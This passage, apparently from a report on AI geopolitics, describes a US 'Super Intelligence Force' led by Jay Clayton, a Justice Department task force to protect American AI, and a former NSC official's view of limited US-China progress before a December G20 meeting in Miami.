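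The United States has also created new institutions. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A month later the Justice Department set up a task force to work with it and protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Consultation and protection could make the American lead more secure, but they would not slow anyone's AI development.

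McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and the future of a tariff truce still to settle.
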